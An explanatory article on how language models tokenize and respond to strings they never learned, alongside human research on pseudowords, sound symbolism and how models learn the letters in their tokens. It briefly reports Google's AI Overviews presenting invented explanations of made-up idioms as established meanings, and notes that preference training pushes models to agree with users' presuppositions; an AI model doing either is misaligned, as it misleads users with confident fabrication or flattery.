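# How language models assign meaning and tone to inputs they have never learned

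## What happens when a language model reads a string it has never learned?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which "Berlin" should be the likely continuation. The program learns these probabilities by training on a very large body of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models.

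No body of text contains everything that a user might type. People misspell words, coin brand names and usernames, and paste in fragments of code. Psychologists and linguists also make up words to study how readers respond to them. These are called *pseudowords*, or nonce words, and they are strings that could be words of the language but are not. *Is a cute puyfred cute?* (Waal and Cassani, 2025), a study of how language models represent invented words, includes the English example "brogmub." A model that receives "brogmub" goes through the same computation as for any other input and produces a prediction.

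### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as *tokens* rather than letters. Tokens are the entries of a fixed vocabulary, and each can be a whole word, a piece of a word, or a few bytes (the units in which computers store text). A separate program, the *tokenizer*, cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, cuts "brogmub" into *b*, *rog*, *m*, *ub*. If a space precedes the word, as it would in the middle of a sentence, the tokenizer includes the space in the first piece and produces *bro*, *gm*, *ub*, so the two versions share only the last piece.

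Real words can also be split differently depending on whether a space comes before them. "Wonderful" becomes *w*, *onder*, *ful* when nothing precedes it, but is a single token after a space. Leaving out the space therefore gives the model a different input. Waal and Cassani put a space before every string when they worked with GPT-2.

The cuts look arbitrary because they come from counting rather than grammar. The usual method is *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which began as a compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at that time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words. They either replaced any other word with an "unknown" symbol or looked it up in a separate dictionary.

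Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary of word pieces. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats this as many times as the designer chooses. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the sample consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". After four merges, the vocabulary contains *low* and a word-final *er*. The tokenizer can then write "lower", which isn't in the sample, as *low* plus *er*.

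In a test of English-to-German translation, a word-level system that replaced unknown words with a single symbol scored 0 out of 100 on words absent from the training text. Systems using byte-pair encoding (BPE) scored between 29 and 34. A system that looked up unknown words in a dictionary scored 37, but the BPE systems scored higher on the larger class of rare words.

This version of BPE could still fail on a character that never appeared in the sample. Radford, Wu and colleagues solved this problem in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, by starting from bytes instead of characters. All digital text is a sequence of bytes, and only 256 different bytes exist, so the tokenizer can spell out any string byte by byte if it has to. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. OpenAI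 notes in the guide to its tokenizer software that a program can convert the tokens back into the original text, so splitting text into tokens loses no information.

BPE is still the usual tokenization method. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten models whose BPE vocabularies range from 32,000 to 262,000 entries. GPT-2's software still has a setting for an unknown token, which points to the end-of-text marker by default. Ordinary text doesn't trigger it, because the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes.

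### From tokens to a prediction

Every token has a number. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used software version of the model, "Hello world" becomes 15496, 995, and the same words after a space become 18435, 995. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that each number serves only to pick out a row in a large table. That row is the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that stands for the token when it enters the model. Such a list is called a *vector*, and you can picture it as a point in a space with many dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding has 768 numbers and the whole table holds about 38.6 million. In the largest, an embedding has 1,600.

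The rows of the table start out as small random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in many passages, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the rows and the rest of the model to make the correct tokens more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings. "Brogmub" has no row of its own, but each of its three pieces does, and whatever those rows encode comes from other text containing the pieces.

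The embeddings, together with a second set of numbers that marks each token's position, then pass through a stack of layers, with 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. In each layer, an *attention* step first lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, in amounts that depend on how well the two vectors match. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank" but has very different vectors in the two sentences after the last layer.

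In GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the invented word "brogmub", the vector at *bro* therefore can't take in anything from *gm* or *ub*, and all three pieces can first combine at *ub*. If the model forms any representation of "brogmub" as a unit, it has to do so there or later in the text.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A formula known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

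p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting outside the model that controls how evenly the probability spreads. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets some probability, and the probabilities always add up to one. Any string can be split into tokens and converted to vectors, so the model makes a prediction even for a word it has never learned. The probability may be spread almost evenly or concentrated on a few tokens, but the model has no separate output for "input not recognised". A reply such as "I don't know that word" is itself a series of tokens, and it appears only if those tokens are more probable than the start of a definition, or if random sampling happens to pick them.

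The program usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. At a temperature setting of 1, a token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. A temperature of 0 means the program always takes the token with the highest score. Users can no longer set the temperature for some newer models, including GPT-5.

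A temperature of 0 does not guarantee a stable answer. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five models, in Italian, which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. In the first experiment, the target was a real word and the options were pseudowords. They ran all 50 items three times. With a plain prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Minerva, an Italian model that the researchers ran on their own machine and that always took the top token, gave the same answer each time on only about half the items, so random sampling can't be the whole explanation. A single reply about an invented word is therefore weak evidence that the model attaches anything stable to it.

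GPT-2 is a *base model*, a model trained only to continue text. Given the line "What does brogmub mean?", a base model may continue with a second question, as if the line came from a quiz, or with a forum user's reply. Chat products use an *instruction-tuned* model, a base model trained further to follow requests, usually in the role of an assistant. Barolo describes two stages of this further training. Developers first train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. Then they collect human judgements of which responses are better and adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

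Both stages can change the reply a great deal by changing the model's probabilities, though the process that turns text into predictions stays the same. An assistant trained to answer questions helpfully will tend to treat "What does brogmub mean?" as a question with an answer, and Barolo notes that training on human preferences also encourages models to agree with what a user presupposes. So when an instruction-tuned model defines the string, the string itself may partly shape the definition, but the model's tendency to offer one at all may come more from the later training.

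### Four kinds of unlearned input

A model can encounter something it has never learned in at least four ways, and an explanation that fits one may be useless for another.

"Brogmub" is a new string made of well-trained pieces. Some pieces are more informative than others. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the Italian pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, and *-etta* is an Italian ending for small things. The same tokenizer splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which isolates a clue that an Italian reader would recognise.

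A different case is a single token that barely appeared in the model's training data. This can happen because developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a separate and smaller sample of text. A string that is frequent in that sample gets its own entry in the vocabulary, but if it hardly occurs in the training text, its embedding stays close to its initial value. Land and Bartolo (2024) call such an entry an *under-trained token* in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. It is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the model receives only row 43453 of the embedding matrix, without separate tokens for *solid* and *gold*.

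Land and Bartolo confirmed the token as under-trained in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained by another group on different text. The token was not among those they confirmed in GPT-2 itself, so whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Some under-trained tokens are also *glitch tokens*, which make a model behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat them.

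A researcher can also skip the tokenizer. According to Hugging Face, GPT-2's software accepts a vector directly in place of a token number, so a researcher can feed in a point that lies between the rows of the embedding table. One such *non-token vector* is the *centroid*, the average of all the token embeddings in a model. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) compares it to the centre of mass of a cloud. Nothing a user types would put exactly this vector into the model, but the layers process it like any other and the model still makes a prediction.

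Finally, a phrase can have no settled meaning even when every word in it is familiar. In April 2025 people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above its search results, would explain idioms that did not exist. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* recounts that the system interpreted "You can't lick a badger twice" to mean that you can't trick someone a second time. The software developer Simon Willison got an equally confident explanation for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", which he had just made up. These were sensible guesses, and a person might well have offered the same ones, but the mistake was presenting them as established meanings.

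### What "assigning meaning" refers to

Saying that a model assigns a meaning or tone to a string means that the string measurably affects the definitions the model writes, the ratings and choices it gives, the numbers inside it, or the text it goes on to produce. It implies nothing about whether the model understands the string or experiences anything.

Definitions are the easiest responses to collect but the hardest to interpret, for the reasons above. Ratings and forced choices are easier to compare with people's answers. A researcher can ask a model to rate how pleasant "brogmub" sounds, for example. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues made the model choose whether *troganerio* was closer to the Italian word for "platoon" or the one for "councillor". Because a forced choice always produces an answer, the result is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as chance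 or the answers of human participants.

For the numbers inside the model, researchers use a *probe*: a small predictor that they train on a model's internal numbers to test what information those numbers hold. Waal and Cassani wanted to know about *valence*, how positive or negative a word seems. They took the embeddings of more than 13,000 English words that people had already rated and fitted a linear formula,

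predicted valence = w · x + b,

in which x is the embedding and training picks the weights w and the constant b. They then applied the same formula to 1,500 pseudowords. Because a pseudoword has several embeddings, they averaged them, so that for "brogmub" x is the mean of the rows for *bro*, *gm* and *ub*. With a linear formula, the prediction for the word is then simply the mean of the predictions for its pieces, and their order makes no difference. Even so, the predictions correlated moderately with the ratings people gave.

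A successful probe shows that the numbers contain information about valence that a simple formula can extract, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

Comparing continuations comes closest to testing how a model uses a string it has never learned. A researcher can give the model "The brogmub came into the room and everyone", measure the probabilities of "smiled" and "screamed" as the next word, then replace "brogmub" with another invented word and measure them again. If the probabilities change, the string affects what the model does next, even if the model would not produce a definition when asked.

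## What do people do with words they have never met?

People meet unfamiliar surnames, drug names and technical terms throughout life. Researchers study how people respond to new words by using pseudowords, because participants cannot have learned a meaning for them. They can also compare the results with how language models respond.

### Grammar

An English speaker who reads "two brogmubs" can tell that brogmubs are countable. Jean Berko found in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) that young children already use word endings this way. She showed them a drawing of a birdlike creature she called a "wug", then showed them two and had them complete the sentence "There are two...". Most said "wugs". They couldn't have remembered this plural, so they must have extended a pattern from other nouns. They did much worse with "tass", whose plural needs an extra syllable, even though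 they knew the word "glasses".

Roger Brown tested whether children use grammar to work out what a new word means. In *Linguistic Determinism and the Part of Speech* (1957), he showed preschool children a picture of hands kneading a mass of material in a container. When he described the picture with "sib" as a verb, the children mostly picked another picture of the same action. They tended to choose the container when he said "a sib" and the material when he said "some sib." Jabberwocky-style texts, which put invented words into ordinary English grammar, give readers the same kind of cue.

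Adults also pay attention to endings. In *When the meaningless make sense*, Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues (2026) made four pseudowords from each of 1,200 Spanish nouns. From *comparación* ("comparison"), they made *comparadera*, which has the real root and a different real suffix; *comparerada*, which has the real root and a scrambled version of that new suffix; *cromapación*, which has a scrambled root and the original suffix; and *cromaperada*, in which both parts are scrambled. Native speakers rated how likely each string was to be a Spanish word, from 1 to 7.

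Pseudowords with a real root and a real suffix got an average rating of 3.9 for how much they looked like words. Those with only a real suffix averaged 3.1, those with only a real root 2.9, and those with neither 2.4. A real suffix therefore made a string look slightly more like a word than a real root did. This may be partly because the materials contained 1,127 different roots but only 108 suffixes, so raters saw the same suffixes repeatedly.

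### Sound and shape

The best-known experiments on *sound symbolism*, a regular association between speech sounds and meanings, use shapes. In 1929 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler presented a rounded shape and a jagged one, together with the words "baluba" (changed to "maluma" in a later edition of his book) and "takete". Most people give the name "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, an effect that Ramachandran and Hubbard made famous in 2001. Edward Sapir also found that English speakers matched "mal" to large objects and "mil" to small ones.

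The sounds of the words or the shapes of their letters could explain the matches. A speaker's lips close for each *b* in "bouba" and round for the first vowel, and the voice continues through the whole word. In "kiki", each *k* interrupts the voice, which makes the sound more abrupt. The letters *b*, *o*, *u* and *a* also look rounder than *k* and *i*. Cuskley and colleagues found that English speakers' matches depended on how angular the letters were when they read the words, and on both letters and sounds when they heard them.

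In *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) tested the effect online with 917 speakers of 25 languages, which used ten writing systems. Participants heard a recording of one word, chose between the two shapes, and then did the same for the other word. They counted as showing the effect only if both choices fitted it. Someone who guessed separately each time would succeed 25% of the time, but the researchers used a stricter baseline of 50%, which assumes that people who have matched one word give the other word the remaining shape.

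An estimated 72% of people matched both words as expected. Under the study's statistical model, the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 56% and 82%. The rate was reliably above 50% in 17 of the 25 languages. All 21 Swedish speakers made the expected matches, but only 36% of the Romanian speakers did, and the Turkish and Mandarin groups also fell below half. The samples for the last three groups were too small to establish that the effect is absent in those languages.

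The result was somewhat stronger for languages written in the Roman alphabet (75%) than for the others (63%). Ćwiek and colleagues tested whether letter shapes explained the effect by asking other people to match the written words to the shapes by appearance alone. These people made the expected match 76% of the time for the Cyrillic versions and only 45% for the Thai versions. These scores did not reliably predict how speakers responded to the recordings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out some influence from letter shapes.

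Better evidence against the spelling explanation comes from people with little or no exposure to the Roman alphabet. Himba speakers in Namibia who could not read showed the effect, and people blind from an early age showed it for shapes they felt by hand. Speakers of Syuba in Nepal and Hunjara in Papua New Guinea did not show the effect. Styles and Gawne suggested that this was because "bouba" and "kiki" contain sounds or combinations that those languages do not allow.

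### Positive and negative tone

In *Valence without meaning*, Gatti, Raveling and colleagues (2024) asked whether people also agree about how pleasant an invented word seems, for example whether "simmy" seems more pleasant than "grawp". They collected judgements of 1,500 English pseudowords from 167 native speakers.

Each participant saw 45 sets of six pseudowords and chose the most positive and the most negative in each set. Each pseudoword appeared in 30 sets. This method, called *best-worst scaling*, is easier for people than rating how positive "grawp" is on a scale from 1 to 9. Each answer orders nine of the fifteen pairs in a set, because the most positive word ranks above the other five and the most negative ranks below the remaining four.

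Sabbatino, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary*, used a simple formula to turn such choices into scores:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If people saw a word 24 times and chose it as best 12 times and as worst 3 times, its score would be (12 − 3)/24, or 0.375. Scores range from −1 to 1. Gatti and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, similar to the one used for chess ratings, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

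To check that the scores weren't noise, the researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and calculated each group's scores separately. The correlation between the groups was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Sabbatino and colleagues did a similar check on 272 nonsense words, which people judged for six emotions. The correlations ranged from 0.60 for surprise to 0.72 for joy and disgust, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for real words. People chose "phrouth" as the most frightening word every time they saw it.

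Gatti and colleagues then looked for information that could explain the judgements. They fitted formulas to ratings of real words and applied them to the pseudowords, a procedure that Waal and Cassani later borrowed. Some formulas used only how often each letter, or each pair of neighbouring letters, occurred in the word. Others used vectors from fastText, a program that represents any string as the sum of vectors for its four-letter sequences. Like a language model's embeddings, these vectors carry information about meaning.

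| Information used | Correlation with ratings of real words | Correlation with ratings of pseudowords |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Letter pairs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| FastText vectors | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| All of these | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Letter counts were almost useless for predicting the valence of real words, presumably because people rate a word like "disaster" by what it refers to. For pseudowords, letter counts predicted people's choices better than anything else in the table.

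However, the pseudowords came from a program called Wuggy, which makes new strings by altering real words, and some still resemble the originals. "Toutured" differs from "tortured" by one letter, and participants judged it to be among the most negative items. They may have thought of "tortured", or taken the string for a misspelling of it, and rated that word instead. Waal and Cassani therefore question whether participants were rating a pseudoword at all. Sabbatino and colleagues suspect the same process in their data, where "juy" and "flike" scored highest for joy.

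Gatti and colleagues tested this explanation by finding the real word spelled most like each pseudoword and using its valence as the prediction, or the average valence if several words were equally close. These predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with people's judgements. Combining them with the letter counts raised the correlation to 0.49, so each source added information that the other lacked.

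Waal and Cassani also tested only the pseudowords that didn't closely resemble one particular real word. They kept 309 that had no real word one edit away but at least three that were two edits away, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one letter. Letter counts predicted the ratings better in this group than in the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.41. The letter effect therefore can't come only from words like "toutured", although a reader may still think of a real word that is two or three edits away.

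People seem to rely more on similar words when they have to come up with a meaning. In a further experiment, Gatti and colleagues asked 101 people to think about the things, actions or concepts that 500 of the pseudowords might name, and to write definitions for the ones they chose. The most similar real word now predicted the judgements better (0.40) than letter counts did (0.35). The judgements themselves hadn't changed much, and their correlation with the earlier ones was 0.77.

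The Spanish pseudowords also help separate the effect of letters from that of familiar words. *Cromapación* contains the same letters as *comparación*, so a formula based on letter counts would give them the same valence. But when Martínez-Tomás and colleagues compared ratings of the pseudowords with ratings of the original nouns, the correlation was strongest where both root and suffix were real, weaker where only the root was real, weaker still where only the suffix was real, and not significant where neither was. Readers seem to carry a particular noun's tone over to a pseudoword mainly when they can recognise the root.

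Average ratings also fell as the strings became less like Spanish words. On a scale from 1 to 9, real nouns averaged 5.4, pseudowords with a real root and suffix averaged 4.5, and fully scrambled ones averaged 3.9. People may dislike invented words partly because they look strange.

Vocabularies contain patterns that people could learn and apply to new words. *Emotional sound symbolism* (Adelman, Estes and Cossu, 2018) analysed about 37,000 words in English, Spanish, Dutch, German and Polish. In all five languages, some speech sounds occurred more often in positive or negative words, and the first sound predicted a word's valence better than later sounds did. Sounds that speakers can produce quickly were more common in negative words.

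Adelman and colleagues interpret this as an early warning system, like other animals' alarm calls. Todesco illustrates the reasoning in *D for Danger! Speech Sounds Convey Emotions* by comparing a snake with a bird. Reacting too slowly to a snake can be fatal, while someone who fails to catch a bird will probably have another chance. But counting sounds in vocabularies does not show that they help anyone escape danger faster, and the patterns can be weak. In *Statistical Relationships Between Phonological Form, Emotional Valence and Arousal of Spanish Words* (2024), a word's sound accounted for only about 3% of the variation in valence among words without prefixes or suffixes.

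### Full definitions

A person can find the made-up word "grawp" unpleasant without knowing what it might mean. In *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, de Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) asked whether people's free definitions of pseudowords are related to the pseudowords themselves.

The first study was exploratory and used definitions from Gatti and colleagues' last experiment, 5,640 for 499 pseudowords and 1,356 for 31 real words. People wrote the definitions, and the language models only measured how close each definition was to each pseudoword.

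For a pseudoword, the researchers took the vectors of its tokens from the model's last layer and averaged them. For a definition, they averaged the vectors of its words. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If people define pseudowords at random, a definition of "sibre" should be no closer to "sibre" than to "visk". Repeating a pseudoword in its own definition could inflate the similarity, so the researchers deleted these repetitions and discarded definitions that still shared a token with the pseudoword.

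They repeated the measurement with 18 models, including GPT-2 in four sizes and several versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. With 17 of them, definitions were significantly closer to their own pseudoword than to the others. The exception was the second-smallest GPT-2. Models that separated matching from non-matching pairs well for real words also tended to do so for pseudowords.

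The effect was small. With the largest GPT-2, the correct pseudoword was the closest of the 499 for 0.6% of definitions, compared with 0.2% by chance. It was among the closest 20 for 6.8%, compared with 4% by chance. On average, a definition therefore contains some information about its pseudoword, but seldom enough to identify it.

In the first study, participants defined only the words they had just picked as most positive or most negative, and picking a word as positive may have led them to write a cheerful definition. So de Varda and colleagues ran a second study and pre-registered it, publishing their plan for collecting and analysing the data before they began. They chose 400 new pseudowords and 400 well-known real words, and 200 people each defined 20 of each kind without rating them first. Every item received ten definitions. For measurement, the researchers used only the largest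 GPT-2, which had shown the strongest effect in the first study.

The effect appeared again. The correct pseudoword ranked first for 0.55% of the definitions (chance 0.25%) and in the top 20 for 7.8% (chance 5%). For real words, the figures were 5.6% and 31%.

Individual answers varied widely. One person defined "visk" as a container for liquids, and another as a disease in which your legs fall off. "Sibre" was a furry animal to one person and a flamboyant hat to another. Some of the closest matches, such as a cry of pain for "groanfuls" and kittens born in a barn for "kittings", have an obvious source. Someone who defined "sulfit" as a salt of sulfurous acid had probably thought of "sulfite".

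Using a model to measure what people mean may be circular, because the model's vector for a pseudoword might be a poor guide to what a person gets from it. De Varda and colleagues therefore added a check that didn't use those vectors. They compared the definitions with one another and found that two definitions of the same pseudoword were, on average, more similar than definitions of different pseudowords. They still used a model to measure the similarity, but only between ordinary English sentences.

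De Varda and colleagues also found that people's definitions matched the model's vectors more closely for longer pseudowords, probably because these offer more material to interpret. The match was also closer for pseudowords containing the token *s*, which readers may have taken as a plural ending, much as the children in Berko's study did with "wugs". Strings with moderately predictable letter sequences produced a closer match than very predictable or very unusual ones. The researchers suggest that a very ordinary-looking string resembles too many English words to point to any particular meaning, while a very odd one resembles too few.

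The researchers told participants to offer a plausible meaning even for words they didn't know, and excluded 30 people who often broke the rules, for instance by writing "I don't know". The study therefore shows what people come up with when they have to interpret a pseudoword, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

### Names

Readers of fiction often meet invented words as characters' names. *You Sound Like an Evil Young Man* (Joosse, Kuscu and Cassani, 2024) studied the polarity (good or evil), gender and age that people infer from such names. Gatti and colleagues point out that fastText vectors predicted polarity in that study, although they did poorly on ordinary pseudowords. One reason may be that novelists know which character is the villain when they choose the names, so fictional names can follow literary habits that random strings do not.

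People also draw meaning from single sounds. According to *Names with /i/ Suit Positive Faces* (2025), people find that names with the vowel of "gleam" suit positive faces. *U.S. English‐Speaking Children and Adults Exhibit a “Gleam‐Glum” Sound Symbolic Effect* (2026) links the vowels of "gleam" and "glum" to positive and negative emotion more generally. People make similar associations with familiar names, pairing "Molly" with rounded silhouettes and "Kate" with sharp ones.

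### Competing explanations

Researchers explain these results in three main ways. An invented word may remind people of a particular word they know. It may contain letters or sounds that are more common in certain kinds of words, so that people respond to a statistical pattern without thinking of any one word. Or the sound itself may suggest a meaning, whatever language the listener speaks, which is sound symbolism in the strict sense.

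Resemblance and statistics are hard to separate because the statistics come from known words. Waal and Cassani removed pseudowords with close neighbours, which helps, but spelling distance is only a rough measure of which words a reader thinks of. A more direct test would be to ask participants which word they thought of, or to compare people who know the similar word with people who don't.

Comparing languages can show whether a sound's emotional tone is learned from vocabulary or comes from sound symbolism proper. Louwerse and Qu (2016), in *Estimating valence from the sound of a word*, found that words beginning with a nasal sound, such as *m* or *n*, tend to be negative in English, Dutch and German but positive in Chinese. They then asked Dutch and Chinese participants to rate words with neutral meanings. Dutch participants rated the words with initial nasals more negatively and Chinese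 participants more positively, matching the pattern in their own language. Both groups should have leaned the same way if nasals had a fixed emotional meaning, so people seem to have learned the association from their vocabulary, at least for this sound.

The evidence on shapes suggests the opposite. In *Matching sounds to shapes*, Loconsole and Regolin (2026) tested newly hatched chicks, whose experience they could control. Both one-day-old and three-day-old chicks chose a spiky shape when they heard "kiki" and a round one when they heard "bouba". Chicks have no vocabulary, so neither similar words nor letter statistics can explain the result. Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language* notes that scientists had long treated the effect as a clue to the origin of language, and that finding it in chickens suggests it may not be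 specific to language.

The explanations are also compatible. Sidhu and colleagues found that English nouns for round objects, such as "balloon" and "hoop", are more likely to contain rounded vowels and sounds made with the lips than nouns for spiky objects. If sound symbolism influenced which words survived, later speakers could learn the resulting pattern from the vocabulary alone.

Language models offer a partial test because they can be trained on text alone, without any recordings of speech. Waal and Cassani used such models, and the embeddings still predicted part of the variation in people's valence ratings. Written language must therefore contain enough information to predict that part, though readers could be arriving at the same ratings through sound.

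## How much does a model know about the letters inside its tokens?

A language model receives the invented word "brogmub" as three token numbers rather than seven letters. The numbers themselves don't show that the first token contains an *r* or that the last one ends in *b*. People judge an invented word's tone partly by its letters, and a model can do the same only if it has learned which letters its tokens contain.

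Watkins (2023), in *The “spelling miracle”*, asks readers to imagine a huge library of English text in which a number replaces every token. You are given 9891, which stands for " cheese", and have to answer 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36, which stands for C-H-E-E-S-E. Nobody tells you which numbers are letters. GPT-3 learned only from sequences like these, yet it could spell most of its tokens.

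### Where spelling information could come from

Watkins offers some vague ideas about how a model could learn the letters in its tokens. Some text spells words out, and a badly formatted document might put "albatross" next to "a l b a t r o s s". The model could then use alphabetical lists to extend what it has learned. If "this" often comes shortly after "the" in glossaries, it probably starts with *t* too. Rhymes in song lyrics could give clues about endings.

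A word also reaches the model in many forms. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, give the example of "dictionary", which is a single token after a space but becomes *d*, *ictionary* without one. The plural after a space becomes *diction*, *aries*, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes *d*, *icion*, *ary*. These sequences occur in similar contexts, so a model makes better predictions if it connects them. It could learn each connection separately, but information about letters would link them all, including forms that never occurred in training. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary" would appear in more than 200 tokenizations in a sample of one large training corpus.

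The same variety makes spelling slower to learn. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them, and the model has to learn how each one relates to the same ten letters.

Grammar and meaning also give clues to a token's letters. About 12% of American English words contain a *y*, but 85% of adverbs do, so a token that behaves like an adverb probably has one. Words that begin with *sl*, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", often have related meanings, so a token's meaning can hint at its first letters.

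### What the embeddings contain

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe on 32,000 tokens to spell each one from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. With embeddings from the medium-sized GPT-2, the probe spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly. When they replaced the embeddings with random vectors, it spelled none.

A probe that has learned to spell "dog" might easily spell "dogs" too, so a stricter test removed from the probe's training set the 20 tokens whose embeddings were most similar to each test token's, along with any other form of the same word. The success rate fell to 16.5%, still far above the control. Many of the wrong answers were close, such as "breach" for "break".

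Kaushal and Mahowald asked the easier question of whether a token contains a particular letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter, and kept all forms of a word in the same set, either training or test. For GPT-J they reported an average F1 score of 93.7. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. With random vectors, the score was 48.4.

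The reported average is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches the score for the letter *z* alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, since the vowels *a*, *e*, *o* and *u* scored only between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano also found that a probe in the earlier method could do fairly well by detecting token length, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. After they matched the lengths, the probes were right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

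### Which sources matter

Kaushal and Mahowald tested how much grammar reveals about a token's letters by giving their probes only its part of speech and whether it was a name. The better of two versions scored 61.2, compared with 49.7 for the control, and did best on *s* and *y*, which are common in English endings. Grammar therefore helps, but it can't account for most of the information about letters in the GPT-J embeddings.

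They also tested varied tokenization by training simple word vectors on text split in different ways. The letter probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's standard tokenizer and 66.0 when 5% of the words were randomly split another way. At 50%, the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared less often. The gain was small, and these vectors come from a much simpler program than a language model.

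Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on web text, and the letter probes reached 66.7% accuracy. When they replaced each vocabulary entry in the training text with a fixed random string, accuracy fell to 53.8%. The replacement turned "She dreams she is dreaming" into "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans", which kept the sentence structure but broke the link between spelling and meaning.

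In another version, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. The text now had no words, so they expected 50%, but the probes reached 58.2%. The extra information came from the tokenizer. Suppose it has a strong rule for merging *b* and *c*. A token that ends in *b* will then seldom come before one that starts with *c*, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. The letters at the edges of tokens therefore affect which tokens appear side by side, and a model can learn this pattern even from nonsense.

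English spelling rules also give models information about the letters inside tokens. Sato and Sasano cut normal text into three-letter pieces, which removed the effect of the merging rules. The probes did no better than chance (50.1%) on pieces at the start of a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, presumably because the earlier letters of an English word limit which letters can follow.

These experiments used one small model, and the web text may have included word lists or spelled-out words, so they don't rule out that the model learned spelling directly. Either way, a model can learn a token's letters only from the text that surrounds the token in its training data.

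### From embedding to written spelling

Watkins gave a version of GPT-3 one example, the spelling of "table", and asked it to spell 500 randomly chosen tokens. It spelled 420 (84%) correctly. Many of the errors had the right beginning and end, such as M-A-N-S-T-E-R-D-E-R for "manslaughter". Others sounded right, such as A-L-I-N-E for "align" and L-E-T-T-E-N-A-N-T for "Lieutenant". Some plausible misspellings may come from people's writing, since "Mohamed" is a common variant of "Mohammed". Watkins had no explanation for the pattern as a whole.

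GPT-3 also tended to complete fragments. When asked to spell "earance", it started to spell "appearance". *SmartyHeaderCode*, a 2023 forum post about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes the same error with tokens such as "ournemouth". It argues that the models would have seen these letters spelled out only as part of the full word. The post also found programming terms, such as "edTextBox", that the models could repeat but not reliably spell. A model can repeat a token by copying it, without the information about its letters that spelling requires.

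Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for the stage at which information about a token's letters appears in a model. They tested four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of them correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9%. Probes on the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but did steadily worse on later letters. In the upper layers, probes identified letters at every position almost perfectly.

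Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model reconstructs most of the spelling as it processes the input. But the upper-layer probes had an advantage. To test the third letter of "token", the researchers gave the model the word followed by "t o", so the vector could also reflect which letters usually follow *to*. By the last layers, the model is also about to output the letter being tested.

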